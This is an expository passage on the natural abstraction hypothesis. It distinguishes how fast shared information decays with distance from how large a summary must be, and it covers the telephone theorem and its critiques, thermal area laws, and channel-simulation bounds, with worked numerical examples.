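# Slow correlation decay and the amount of shared information in natural abstraction arguments

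## Two separate claims about what distant parts of a system share

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why high-level concepts work so well. It says that most systems affect distant things through only a few properties, and that people and other minds, including artificial ones, end up with concepts for those properties. For example, a litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how it will push on a piston. Similarly, the atoms in a gear are constantly moving, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. In 2021, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), set out a programme for testing the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the concepts inside an AI system should be easier to find and to match with human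 ones.

### The argument from distance

The case for the hypothesis begins with locality. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth starts from the light-speed limit. A thing can act directly only on its immediate surroundings, so any influence on something remote has to travel through whatever lies between. His post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) gives the example of measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The heat reaches the thermometer through many layers of air molecules, and small unpredictable currents disturb it on the way. The thermometer can still give the toaster's rough temperature, but not the motion of a particular atom in the heating element. Chaos adds to this loss of information. When balls bounce around in a box, a tiny uncertainty about their starting positions soon grows until only the quantities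 that the motion conserves remain predictable, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

Wentworth draws from this a claim he calls abstractability. He writes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into "a summary much lower-dimensional than the system itself".

There is a gap between the premises and that conclusion. Locality, layers and noise are reasons to expect a loss, and abstractability concerns the size of what is left. A process that destroys all but a billionth of the detail in 10²² molecules still leaves something like 10¹³ numbers, which nobody would call a compact summary. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long critical review of Wentworth's programme, reconstructs the argument in steps and adds a speed to it: most information disappears over long distances,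 and because of chaos this happens "quite quickly". The same review also points out that the programme's theorems do not show the surviving information to be low-dimensional. So two claims need separate names:

- **The decay claim:** the information that two regions share falls fast as the distance between them grows.
- **The size claim:** whatever two regions still share at a given distance fits into a small summary.

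The size claim needs the qualifier "at a given distance". In the review's example, a gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. A summary that is adequate for someone in another galaxy may therefore be useless to someone near the gear.

### Measuring what two regions share

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. If H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to pin X down, then

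I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

A fair coin flip and a perfect record of its result share one bit of mutual information, while flips of two separate coins share none. Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, mutual information captures every kind of dependence between two variables, which is why *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) uses it to compare arrays of interacting atoms with written text. For example, a number drawn at random from −1, 0 and 1 has zero correlation with its square, but the two share 0.92 bits. For two weakly dependent coins or Gaussian variables, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so if the correlation falls as 1/distance, the mutual information falls as 1/distance².

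X and Y can be single sites or whole regions, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two cases. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how much of a long text a language model has to remember, defines mutual information for both. Two-point mutual information is measured between two single tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text) as a function of the distance between them. Block mutual information, which the paper calls bipartite, is measured between the two parts of a stretch of text cut at one point, with each part treated as a single variable.

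The sum of the two-point values can be larger or smaller than the block value. If we toss a fair coin and write the result in a hundred places on the left and a hundred on the right, each of the 10,000 left-right pairs shares one bit, but the two blocks share only one bit in total because every place records the same toss. If we instead toss two fair coins on the left and put a marker on the right that shows whether they match, neither coin alone gives any information about the marker, so every two-point value between left and right is zero. But the two coins together determine the marker, so the blocks share one bit.

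Block mutual information also depends on both the size of the blocks and the width of the gap between them. Chen and colleagues cut text into two halves with no gap between them, so their measurements show how the total shared information grows with block size. The natural abstraction argument is about large regions separated by a wide gap.

### Fast and slow decay

The simplest model of noise in layers is a chain of unreliable copies. A coin is tossed and the result is copied, then the copy is copied, and so on, with a one in ten chance of error each time. The first copy carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss, the tenth carries 0.008 and the twentieth about 0.0001. After the first few copies, the information shrinks by a factor of about 0.64 with each copy. This is exponential decay, a fall by a constant factor over each fixed distance. Any exponential decay has a correlation length,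 the distance over which the quantity shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, and almost nothing is left after a few correlation lengths.

Power-law decay is a fall like the distance raised to a negative power. Here are two invented curves, in bits of mutual information, one of each kind:

| Distance | Exponential (halves every 10 steps) | Power law (5 divided by the distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
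| 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.005 |

Someone who measured only at distances 10 and 20 could not tell the curves apart, but at 1,000 steps they differ by a factor of more than 10²⁷. The exponential curve has a correlation length of about 14 steps. The power law has no correlation length, because doubling the distance always halves the shared information, whether from 10 to 20 or from ten million to twenty million.

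In what follows, "fast" decay means exponential and "slow" decay means power-law. These labels are a little crude, since a power law with a steep exponent, such as distance to the minus eighth, falls to almost nothing over a short distance. They also describe only the ratio between the amounts of information shared at two distances. A thousand of the coin chains side by side share a thousand times as much information as a single chain at every distance, but the decay rate is the same.

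### Summaries, in bits and in dimensions

A summary of region X for predicting region Y is a function f(X) that keeps information X contains about Y. An exact summary keeps all of this information, so I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y). An approximate summary loses at most a stated number of bits of it.

Tolerating even a small error can make the required summary much smaller. The twentieth copy in the coin chain shares only about 0.0001 bits with the original toss, but an exact summary must keep the full bit recording the toss, because heads and tails still lead to slightly different odds. If an error of 0.001 bits is allowed, the summary can be empty. The entropy of an exact summary is always at least the shared information, I(X;Y), but I(X;Y) gives no upper bound on it.

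A summary can also be "small" in two senses, by having few bits of entropy or few dimensions (real-valued quantities). A single length measured to 50 binary digits is one dimension and 50 bits. Conversely, many dimensions can carry little shared information. For example, if two regions each have a thousand independent Gaussian quantities, and each quantity has a correlation of 0.01 with its counterpart in the other region and is uncorrelated with everything else, the regions share about 0.07 bits in all. An exact linear summary still needs all thousand numbers. Counting dimensions is meaningful only if the summary has to vary continuously with the state of the region, since otherwise anyone could combine two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

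Wentworth's examples nearly always count dimensions. The gear has one angle. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a sled's speed depends on perhaps a dozen variables out of billions, and in the AXRP interview, six parameters give the position of a water bottle that contains a mole of particles. But the argument from noise is most directly about bits. Noise reduces the number of reliable digits in a quantity long before it removes the quantity, so it can shrink a summary in bits without lowering its dimension. Whether the dimension also falls depends on how much error is acceptable. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* previews a result of this kind for Gaussian variables, in which a shared concept loses whole components one at a time as correlations weaken with distance.

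More recently, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) made other parts of the idea more precise. It defines a natural latent as a variable that makes the separate parts of a system independent once its value is known, and whose value can be determined from each part alone. The standard example is the temperature of well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Each chunk has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in one chunk give no information about the molecules in another. Such a variable does not always exist, and the definition does not require it to be small. For two identical pages of a million random bits each, the natural latent is the entire page.

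### Four combinations

Since a rate and an amount are different things, a system could in principle combine them in any of four ways.

| Decay with distance | Shared at a given distance | What the combination would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Little | Both claims hold. A small summary is enough nearby, and far away there is hardly anything to summarise. |
| Fast | Much | The decay claim holds and the size claim fails at short range. Neighbouring regions need a large summary, remote ones almost none. |
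| Slow | Little | The decay claim fails and the size claim holds. A small summary is enough, and it stays useful at long range. |
| Slow | Much | Both claims fail. Even regions far apart need a large summary. |

Evidence has to settle which rows contain real systems, and how many. Sorting systems into rows is difficult because "little" and "much" are relative. A thousand bits is very little information for a litre of gas but a lot for a paragraph. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* notes that raw figures from different systems are not directly comparable, because a single site holds more entropy in one system than in another and because a distance counted in tokens depends on how the text is divided. Abstractability is also relative, since it concerns a summary much smaller than the system. How the shared amount grows with the size of the regions is a better measure than any single number.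 It may level off, increase slowly, or grow in proportion to their size.

Power-law decay makes the distinction between the two claims important. With exponential decay, treating the two claims as one does little harm, because a few correlation lengths away both are true up to a tiny error, at least for regions of moderate size. With power-law decay, there is no distance beyond which two regions are effectively independent. Power laws occur in written language and in physical systems at a critical point (the setting, such as a particular temperature, at which the correlation length becomes infinite).

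Adding up the two-point mutual information between sites can give a total far above or far below what two halves of a system actually share, as the copied coin and the matching marker show. Such a total is only a rough guide, but it shows why slow decay looks like a problem for small summaries. Suppose we cut a long line of sites in two and add up the two-point mutual information of every pair that straddles the cut. There is one such pair at distance 1, two at distance 2, and so on, so the number of pairs grows with distance while the information in each pair falls. For the exponential curve in the table of decay, the information falls fast enough that the total levels off at about 208 bits however long the line is. For the power law, the total keeps growing as the line gets longer. It is about 6,900 bits for halves of 1,000 sites each, and ten times that for halves ten times as long. If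 the two halves did share that much, no summary of fixed size in bits could carry it.

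## What the telephone theorem proves about information at long distances

The telephone theorem is the closest the natural abstraction programme comes to a proof of abstractability, and for a time Wentworth treated it as nearly a proof. In a 2021 progress report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called it his most exciting result of the previous six months. The theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually scrambled by the end, but the last player may still be able to guess the message's length, because length passes from player to player more reliably than content. The theorem generalises this to any system in which information has to cross an endless series of layers.

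### The theorem

Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make what lies inside the set independent of what lies outside it. Wentworth's example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a box that someone closes and later opens. What happens inside can affect the rest of the world only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened.

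Suppose we surround a toaster with a thin shell of air, then with an endless series of larger shells. Let M0 be the state of the toaster and M1, M2, … the states of the shells, from the innermost outward. Any influence has to cross the shells in order, so the states form a Markov chain, M0 → M1 → M2 → …, and someone who knows the state of one shell learns nothing more about the toaster from the shells further out. The layers can also be successive snapshots in time of all the molecules in a box of gas.

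For every such chain, there are functions f1, f2, f3 and so on with two properties:

- fn(Mn) keeps all the information that layer n contains about M0.
- fn(Mn) and fn+1(Mn+1) become equal in the limit of large n.

Wentworth calls the equality between neighbouring layers a deterministic constraint. In the telephone game, if every player passed on a message exactly as long as the one they heard, length would be such a constraint. In the box of gas, the constraints are the conserved quantities, such as the total energy. Any information about M0 that survives to unlimited distances must be carried by quantities that stay the same, or very nearly the same, from layer to layer.

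### The proof

The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Someone who copies a copy, without access to the original, cannot add information about the original. The shared information therefore never rises along the chain:

I(M0;M1) ≥ I(M0;M2) ≥ I(M0;M3) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A sequence that starts at a finite value, never rises, and never goes below zero must approach some limit, which may be zero. The loss from one layer to the next must therefore approach zero.

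The next step is to work out what two neighbouring layers have in common if no information disappears between them. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang does this for variables with finitely many values. The loss between the first two layers is

I(M0;M1) − I(M0;M2) = I(M0;M1 | M2).

The right-hand side is the information that layer 1 would still add about M0 for someone who already knew layer 2. If it is zero, layer 1 adds nothing to layer 2. Layer 2 never adds anything to layer 1, because it lies further along the chain. So someone who sees only layer 1, someone who sees only layer 2 and someone who sees both must all assign the same probabilities to the possible states of M0:

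P(M0 | M1) = P(M0 | M2).

These probabilities, called posteriors, are the functions fn in the theorem. Lang also proves the converse, that equal posteriors imply equal information.

For example, let M0 be a colour, red or black, chosen by a coin toss. Let M1 be a card drawn at random from the half of the pack with that colour, and let M2 be a note of the card's suit. M1 has 52 possible values and M2 has four, but each carries exactly one bit about M0, because either one determines the colour. The seven of hearts and the word "hearts" both make red certain. The deterministic constraint is that the colour of the card equals the colour of the suit, and the posterior for M0 depends only on that colour.

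In most chains the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so the posteriors only approach each other. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner, gave the first full proof for this case. A small loss makes the two posteriors close with high probability, and the chance that they differ by more than any fixed amount tends to zero.

### Constraints that hold only in the limit

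Wentworth's post describes "the big loophole", which is that no constraint has to hold exactly at any particular layer. His example begins with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Layer n has 2ⁿ strings, none of which is an exact copy of any string in the layer before.

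Even so, some information about the original length survives. All the strings in layer n together give as much information about the original as a single measurement with an error of σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ). This error is 0.71σ at the first layer, 0.87σ at the second and 0.9995σ at the tenth, and it approaches σ but never exceeds it. The average length of the strings in a layer carries this information. Because the errors are independent, they largely cancel in the average, and they cancel more completely as the layers grow. The average typically shifts by about 0.02σ between layers 10 and 11, and by about 0.0007σ between layers 20 and 21.

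In a single line of strings, by contrast, each string serves as the pattern for just one successor, and the errors add up to σ√n after n copies. If we know the original length beforehand only to within a standard deviation of 10σ, the first copy carries 3.3 bits about it, the hundredth 0.5 and the ten-thousandth 0.007. In the long run, the information in the line falls in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law. In the tree, it starts at 3.8 bits and never drops below 3.3. The theorem covers both cases, with a limit of zero for the line and 3.3 bits for the tree.

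In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth summarises the theorem as the claim that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and describes the constraints as quantities that are exactly equal between two parts of a system. Taken literally, this would mean that the tree loses all information, since the averages of two neighbouring layers have zero probability of being exactly equal. Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that people who know the theorem only from such summaries are likely to miss the loophole for constraints that hold only in the limit. Wentworth suspects that every such constraint involves an average of independent errors, as in the tree, but he has not proved it.

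The size of the summary depends on how many strings the process begins with. The tree's twentieth layer contains more than a million strings, and a single number summarises them all because the process began with one string. If we began with a million strings and gave each its own tree, a million averages would remain.

### A chain with any rate and any amount

The proof says nothing about how quickly the information approaches its limit, or how much is left on the way. A chain that sometimes erases its message shows how much freedom this leaves. Take a message of k random bits. At step n, the message passes on whole with probability n/(n+1), and otherwise a blank replaces it. A blank stays blank for ever. The chance that the message is still there after n steps is

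1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1) = 1/(n+1).

A surviving message gives all k bits and a blank gives none, so I(M0;Mn) = k/(n+1). The table compares two erasure chains with a chain that copies everything perfectly, with information measured in bits.

| Step | Erasure, k = 1,000,000 | Erasure, k = 1 | Perfect copying, k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
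| 99 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

The two erasure chains have exactly the same power-law decay, but one carries a million times as much information as the other at every step. If we keep the same message but let it survive each step with probability one half, the information falls exponentially, to k/2ⁿ. Other survival probabilities give any other curve that never rises. The telephone theorem holds for all of these chains.

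The figure of 999 bits at step 1,000 is an average, and it is also a poor guide to the size of the summary. About one run in a thousand delivers the entire million-bit message and the others deliver nothing, so an exact summary of that layer needs room for a million bits.

In the extreme case of perfect copying, the posterior at every layer identifies the whole message, so the deterministic constraint is the message itself and no information is lost. Error-corrected computer files come close, as does starlight, which one reader of Wentworth's post raised as a case of information travelling a long way in a single hop. Wentworth replied that the light still crosses many layers of nearly empty space, each of which conserves the information almost perfectly. That fits the theorem, but it also means that a lot of detail can travel a long way.

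With the further assumption that every step applies the same noisy channel with finitely many states, the information approaches its limit exponentially fast. Each step multiplies the probabilities by the same finite matrix, so differences either persist or shrink by a roughly constant factor. The chain of coin copies with a one in ten chance of error behaves this way. The result does not apply to the erasure chain with a power law, because its channel becomes more reliable at each step, or to the single line of strings, because a length can take infinitely many values. It usually does not apply to nested blankets in space either, because each is larger than the last. This is the case in the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of interacting spins.

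Even where it applies, the finite-channel result gives the natural abstraction argument limited help, because the decay can be very slow. If the chance of error in copying the coin is one in a million instead of one in ten, the decay is still exponential, but once it sets in the information takes about 170,000 copies to halve. The result also does not limit the amount of shared information, because any number of chains can run side by side. The number of variables in a layer does limit how much information can cross it, but that limit does not depend on the telephone theorem.

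### The dispute over low dimension

Wentworth at first drew a stronger conclusion. In a passage that *Natural Abstractions* quotes, he restates abstractability and says that, if his proofs hold up, the claim is "now basically proven", but notes that he has not yet addressed the "dimension" of the summary. Elsewhere he wrote that, by the telephone theorem, the distant parts of a large system interact only through "some relatively low-dimensional summary".

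Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the theorem gives no information about the size of the summary, either at a large finite distance or in the limit. Their counterexample is a chain that preserves all information. They also objected to treating dimension as a remaining detail, since the claim is about low dimension. They agree that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they think the evidence for this comes from intuition and examples, and that further evidence will probably have to be empirical.

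Wentworth conceded most of this. He replied that he had been a bit overexcited when he wrote the passage. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume for a while that deterministic constraints were low-dimensional in practice, and he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". We know from studying gases that the box of gas has only a handful of conserved quantities that matter, which makes the intuition easy to understand. The telephone theorem doesn't imply this, and it would hold equally well for a gas with a billion conserved quantities.

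Lang has also questioned how much content the theorem has. In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, he gave what he called an uncharitable summary: keeping the posterior is enough to predict M0 from layer n, which is true by definition, and a chain cannot keep losing information at the same rate forever. Lang suggested that Wentworth really wants to replace the posterior with something like a temperature, a volume or an average, but he saw no general method for finding such quantities. Wentworth argues that the theorem makes the problem more tractable. Computing the distribution of distant variables directly involves integrals over enormous numbers of noise variables, whereas finding a conserved quantity means solving equations, which is hard but much easier. This is an advantage if the conserved quantities are few enough to find and write down.

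Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organization, objected instead that the theorem applies only to the infinite case, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of any sensible result about finite cases. He had the same objection to a related theorem of Wentworth's that needs infinitely many variables. He wanted the theory to explain ordinary concepts such as "window", and pointed out that the world contains only finitely many windows.

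Soares's complaint is slightly too strong, because the proof does bound the loss in finite chains. The total loss across all steps cannot exceed the information in the first layer, so the average loss over N further steps is at most I(M0;M1)/N. But this bound is extremely weak for large systems. Suppose the first layer carries one bit for each of the 10²² molecules in a litre of air, and the information then crosses a metre in a billion layers, each a nanometre thick. The bound permits an average loss of ten trillion bits per layer over the whole metre, so it barely constrains what happens at any point along the way.

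Wentworth has accepted that finite approximations are the right way forward and that moving to them was harder than he expected. He has also said that just adding error terms to the original argument gives weak results. In their later work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell use conditions that do not require an infinite chain.

### Which end of the chain varies

Lang raised another problem, about the direction of prediction. In the theorem, M0 stays fixed while the layer Mn moves away from it, and the summary is a function of the distant layer, used to predict the thing nearby. An abstraction such as the angle of a gear is instead a function of the thing nearby that helps to predict what happens far away.

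Mutual information is the same in both directions, but the size of an exact summary can differ. In the erasure chain, a distant layer is nearly always blank, so its summary for predicting M0 is nearly always just the word "blank". An exact summary of M0 for predicting the distant layer must contain the whole message, because at every finite distance there is some chance that the message has survived, and if it has, every bit matters. As with the coin copies, only an approximate summary can shrink with distance.

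There are also many directions in which to move away from an object, and different sequences of blankets may conserve different things. If each line of a thousand-line page is copied reliably along its own route to a different reader, the summary for each reader is a single line, but a summary that works for all of them is the entire page. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth noted that an enormous number of blanket sequences are possible, each with its own conserved features, and listed as an open question whether some compact description covers them all.

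### A theorem that assumes low dimension

Wentworth's other main result from 2021 does involve dimension. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* extends a classical statistical theorem about when a large data set has a short summary. Suppose we want to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a thousand independent samples. Once we have computed the samples' mean and variance, we can discard the samples, because these two numbers contain all the information in the data about the distribution. Two numbers would still be enough for a million samples. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

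Most families of distributions have no sufficient statistic of fixed dimension. According to the original theorem, for independent samples from the same distribution, one exists exactly when the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that its probabilities have the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here x is a sample and θ stands for the unknown parameters. In the formula, x and θ interact only through the product of two short vectors, g(x) and u(θ), and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The sufficient statistic is the sum of g(x) over all samples.

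Wentworth's generalisation drops the requirement that the samples be independent and identically distributed. The variables may interact, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If a D-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, nearly all the variables must still follow the exponential form. When the variables are independent but not identically distributed, at most D of them can be exceptions. When they interact, the exceptions come in clusters of neighbours. Wentworth estimates that a circuit of simple two-input logic gates would have fewer than 36D exceptions, so with D = 10, fewer than 360 of a million variables would be exceptions.

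The generalised theorem assumes that the dimension D is low. If D is as large as the number of variables, every variable may be an exception, and the theorem places no constraint on the distribution. In a discussion with readers of his telephone post, Wentworth said that the generalised theorem does not exclude high-dimensional correlations at long range, but that it greatly narrows the possible distributions if something else excludes them. One candidate he had in mind was the telephone theorem, if its deterministic constraints turned out to be few. The telephone theorem does not determine how many constraints there are, so the two results together still have to assume that the summary is small.

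This theorem also needs a careful definition of "dimension". A reader pointed out under the post that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so the theorem seems false unless something rules such encodings out. A smoothness condition on the summary would exclude them.

In statistical mechanics, the standard distributions are exponential families whose features g are conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and the number of particles. Wentworth conjectured that abstractions in general have this form, with the telephone theorem's constraints as the features, and hoped this would be another link between the two results. By 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof he was counting on was wrong, and that he thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being wrong.

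### Plateaus at finite distances

Most useful concepts matter at moderate rather than infinite distances, so Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest studying the whole curve of I(M0;Mn) and looking for plateaus, where the shared information hardly changes. Suppose an object has 1,000 bits of fine detail that lose half their information every 5 steps, and 10 other bits that lose half only every 10,000 steps. By step 100, practically all the fine detail has gone, and the object shares 9.9 bits with its surroundings. At step 1,000 it still shares 9.3 bits. The same 10 bits are a good summary at almost any distance in between, although they too will eventually vanish. A gear's speed of rotation could be such a plateau.

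Wentworth has proposed a version that needs no chain. It starts with a target quantity Y and many variables that together carry information about it. The procedure removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss cannot exceed the entropy of Y, so if Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, at least one removal must lose no more than 0.01 bits. At that point, the remaining variables are highly redundant, since losing any one of them makes almost no difference. The hypothesis is that the interesting abstractions occur at such points.

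This argument guarantees a single step that loses little information, but not a long plateau or a low one. With slow decay, such a step can be misleading. In the erasure chain with a million-bit message, the step after the thousandth loses just one bit out of 999, so the curve looks flat there, but about half of those 999 bits are gone by step 2,000 and three quarters by step 4,000. To find a real plateau, we have to compare distances by their ratio and check whether the information stays nearly constant while the distance doubles several times. A pure power law never passes that test, because each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining information. One early reader of Wentworth's post described an everyday version of this, in which someone walking away from a picture keeps losing detail at every distance. Under a pure power law, an observer can still choose a summary for a particular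 distance and error tolerance, but no distance on the curve is a natural place to stop.

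## Upper bounds on shared information that hold at any decay rate

If every influence between region A and region B passes through a third set of variables, A and B cannot share more information than that set can hold, whether correlations fall exponentially or as a power law. The telephone theorem, by contrast, puts no useful limit on how much two regions share at a finite distance.

### The cut bound

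Suppose S is a Markov blanket between A and B. Then A → S → B is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;S) ≤ H(S).

The second step holds because no variable can carry more information than its own entropy. If S consists of n sites with d possible states each, H(S) is at most n log₂ d. Any separating set gives a valid bound, and the smallest one usually gives the best. If the only link between two huge blocks of two-state sites is a wire three sites wide and three sites high, the blocks share at most nine bits. The same bound applies to a language model with a fixed-size memory, since everything it carries forward from the start of a text must pass through that memory.

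The bound in bits is useful only if S has finite entropy. For example, if two machines interact only through the angle of a shaft, that angle is a one-dimensional summary, but H(S) is infinite because an exact angle has infinitely many digits.

### The area law at every temperature

*Area laws in quantum systems* (Wolf, Verstraete and colleagues, 2007) applies this reasoning to lattice models in thermal equilibrium, where the energy is a sum of terms that each involve a few nearby sites. At temperature T, a configuration with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probability is a product of local factors. Once we fix the sites on the surface of a region, the product splits into one part for the interior and another for the outside, so the two are independent.

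Let ∂A be the sites in A that interact directly with something outside A. For any region B outside A,

I(A;B) ≤ H(∂A) ≤ |∂A| log₂ d,

where |∂A| is the number of sites in ∂A. This is an area law: the limit on block mutual information grows with the surface of the region and not with its volume. The temperature does not appear in the final bound. Changing it alters the size of the local factors, but not which sites they connect. The bound is therefore the same for a hot magnet, whose correlations decay exponentially, and for a magnet at its critical point, whose correlations follow a power law.

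For example, a block of 100 by 100 by 100 two-state sites might sit in a larger lattice where each site interacts only with its six nearest neighbours. Of the block's million sites, 98³ = 941,192 have all their neighbours inside the block, and the other 58,808 form its outer layer. The block therefore shares at most 58,808 bits with the rest of the lattice, even if the lattice is infinite and the two-point values across the surface add up to far more.

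The outer layer is also an exact summary of the block, because nothing deeper inside helps predict the outside once the layer is known. So for these models, the natural abstraction argument has a summary much smaller than the system. The layer makes up 5.9% of the block, and 0.6% of a block ten times as wide.

This limit still allows far more than a handful of variables, since a cube of 10²² two-state sites has about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them on its surface. The limit also stays the same as B moves away, so it gives no reason to expect a smaller summary at long range. The surface stops growing with the size of the region only in one dimension. A stretch of a chain with nearest-neighbour interactions has two end sites, so it shares at most two bits with everything else, whatever its length.

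The bound also depends on the range of the interactions. If each site interacts with others up to five steps away along the lattice directions, the layer must be five sites thick and contains 271,000 of the million sites. If every site interacts directly with every other, the layer is the whole block and the bound is trivial.

### A tighter bound from the energy

A bound that is the same at all temperatures cannot show what changes with temperature. The 2022 review *Quantum many-body systems in thermal equilibrium* notes that thermal area laws are too general to signal a phase transition. Wolf and colleagues derive a second bound, which does depend on temperature.

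The equilibrium distribution has the lowest possible free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature T times the entropy. Suppose we replace this distribution with one in which A and the rest of the lattice, B, keep their own internal statistics but are independent. This raises the entropy by exactly I(A;B) and changes the average energy only through the interactions that cross the surface between A and B. The free energy cannot fall, so T × I(A;B) is at most the rise in the average energy of those interactions.

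The block of a million sites has 60,000 neighbouring pairs that cross its surface. The critical temperature of the three-dimensional Ising model is about 4.51 in units of the interaction strength, and breaking the dependence between the block and its surroundings raises the energy by about 0.33 per pair in the same units. The bound is then 60,000 × 0.33 / 4.51, or about 4,400 nats (roughly 6,300 bits). At this temperature, where correlations decay most slowly, the block therefore shares less than a hundredth of a bit per site with the rest of the magnet.

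The energy bound also covers quantum systems, where the Markov argument generally fails. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) gives the bound for any fixed positive temperature. It does not assume a spectral gap (a minimum energy needed to excite the system), which often accompanies fast decay. The bound becomes useless as the temperature approaches zero. *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* (2008) contrasts this with the classical bound, which depends only on the boundary and the number of states per site.

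Fast decay implies an area law. Wolf and colleagues use mutual information to define a correlation length, the width of gap that always cuts the shared information to less than half its value with no gap. If this length is finite, the shared information is at most proportional to the length times the surface area. The converse fails because some critical systems also obey an area law.

Without short-range interactions, slow decay can break the area law. Wolf and colleagues consider a line of spins in matched pairs, where the chance that two spins are partners falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance between them. The information a block shares with its surroundings then grows with the logarithm of the block's length, whereas a one-dimensional area law would require it to level off. Images and text are not guaranteed to have short-range interactions, so Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues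 (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, had to measure whether they obey the area law.

### A fraction of a bit and an infinite summary

In the lattice models, the surface limits both the shared information and the size of an exact summary. In general, however, a limit on the shared information does not limit the size of an exact summary.

Let A be the bias of a coin, meaning its probability of landing heads, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Let B be the result of one flip. The flip has one bit of entropy, and knowing the bias reduces this to about 0.72 bits on average, so A and B share about 0.28 bits. But an exact summary has to distinguish a bias of 0.5 from a bias of 0.5001, because they give different odds for the flip. It must therefore keep the whole real number, which is one-dimensional but takes infinitely many bits to specify.

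Rounding solves the problem here. Suppose the summary records only which of several equal intervals contains the bias:

| Intervals | Summary size (bits) | Information about the flip (bits) | Lost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.189 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.251 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.270 | 0.008 |

Three bits keep 97% of what the bias reveals about the flip.

Approximation does not always help this much. In the million-bit erasure chain, the message shares 999 bits with step 1,000. A summary of the message that keeps half of this information needs 500,000 bits, because each message bit contributes only a thousandth of a bit of shared information. A summary that loses at most one bit of the shared information needs about 999,000 bits.

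### What a short message can do

There is a task for which the shared information nearly determines the cost. Suppose Alice knows the state of A, and wants Bob to produce a random value of B with exactly the right probabilities given that state. They also have access to the same random numbers. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, proved that Alice can do this with a message of average length at most

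I(A;B) + log₂(I(A;B) + 1) + 5 bits.

Alice and Bob use the random numbers to generate the same ordered list of possible values of B, in which values that are common overall tend to come early. Alice picks a value using a rule that gives the correct probabilities for her value of A, and sends its position in the list. The more A changes the odds for B, the further down the list her pick typically is. On average, the logarithm of the position exceeds the shared information by no more than about 1.5 bits. The rest of the overhead comes from encoding a position that has no fixed upper limit.

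For a pair of regions that share 58,808 bits, the total overhead is at most 21 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2026) shows that when I is large, the worst case of the underlying lemma needs I + log₂ I + 0.08 bits of entropy, apart from terms that vanish as I grows. No improvement to the lemma can therefore remove the logarithm, but it is tiny compared with I.

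This message is not a summary in the sense natural abstraction needs. In the coin example, Alice can flip the coin herself and send the result, which takes one bit. Bob then has a flip with the right probabilities, but it shares only 0.08 bits with the real flip he might want to predict, less than a third of what the bias would give him. In the erasure chain, Alice can decide at random whether the message survives, and send all million bits about once in a thousand runs. The average is only about 1,000 bits because she sends almost nothing in the other runs.

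Li and El Gamal also prove a result for descriptions that Bob can read without shared random numbers. Given a measure of error and a tolerance, the average length needs to exceed R by only about log₂(R + 1) + 6 bits, where R is the smallest amount of information that any description within the tolerance can carry about A. If the error is the loss of information about B, this result bounds the average length of an approximate summary. But R can be far larger than I(A;B), as it is in the erasure chain.

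### Excess entropy and statistical complexity

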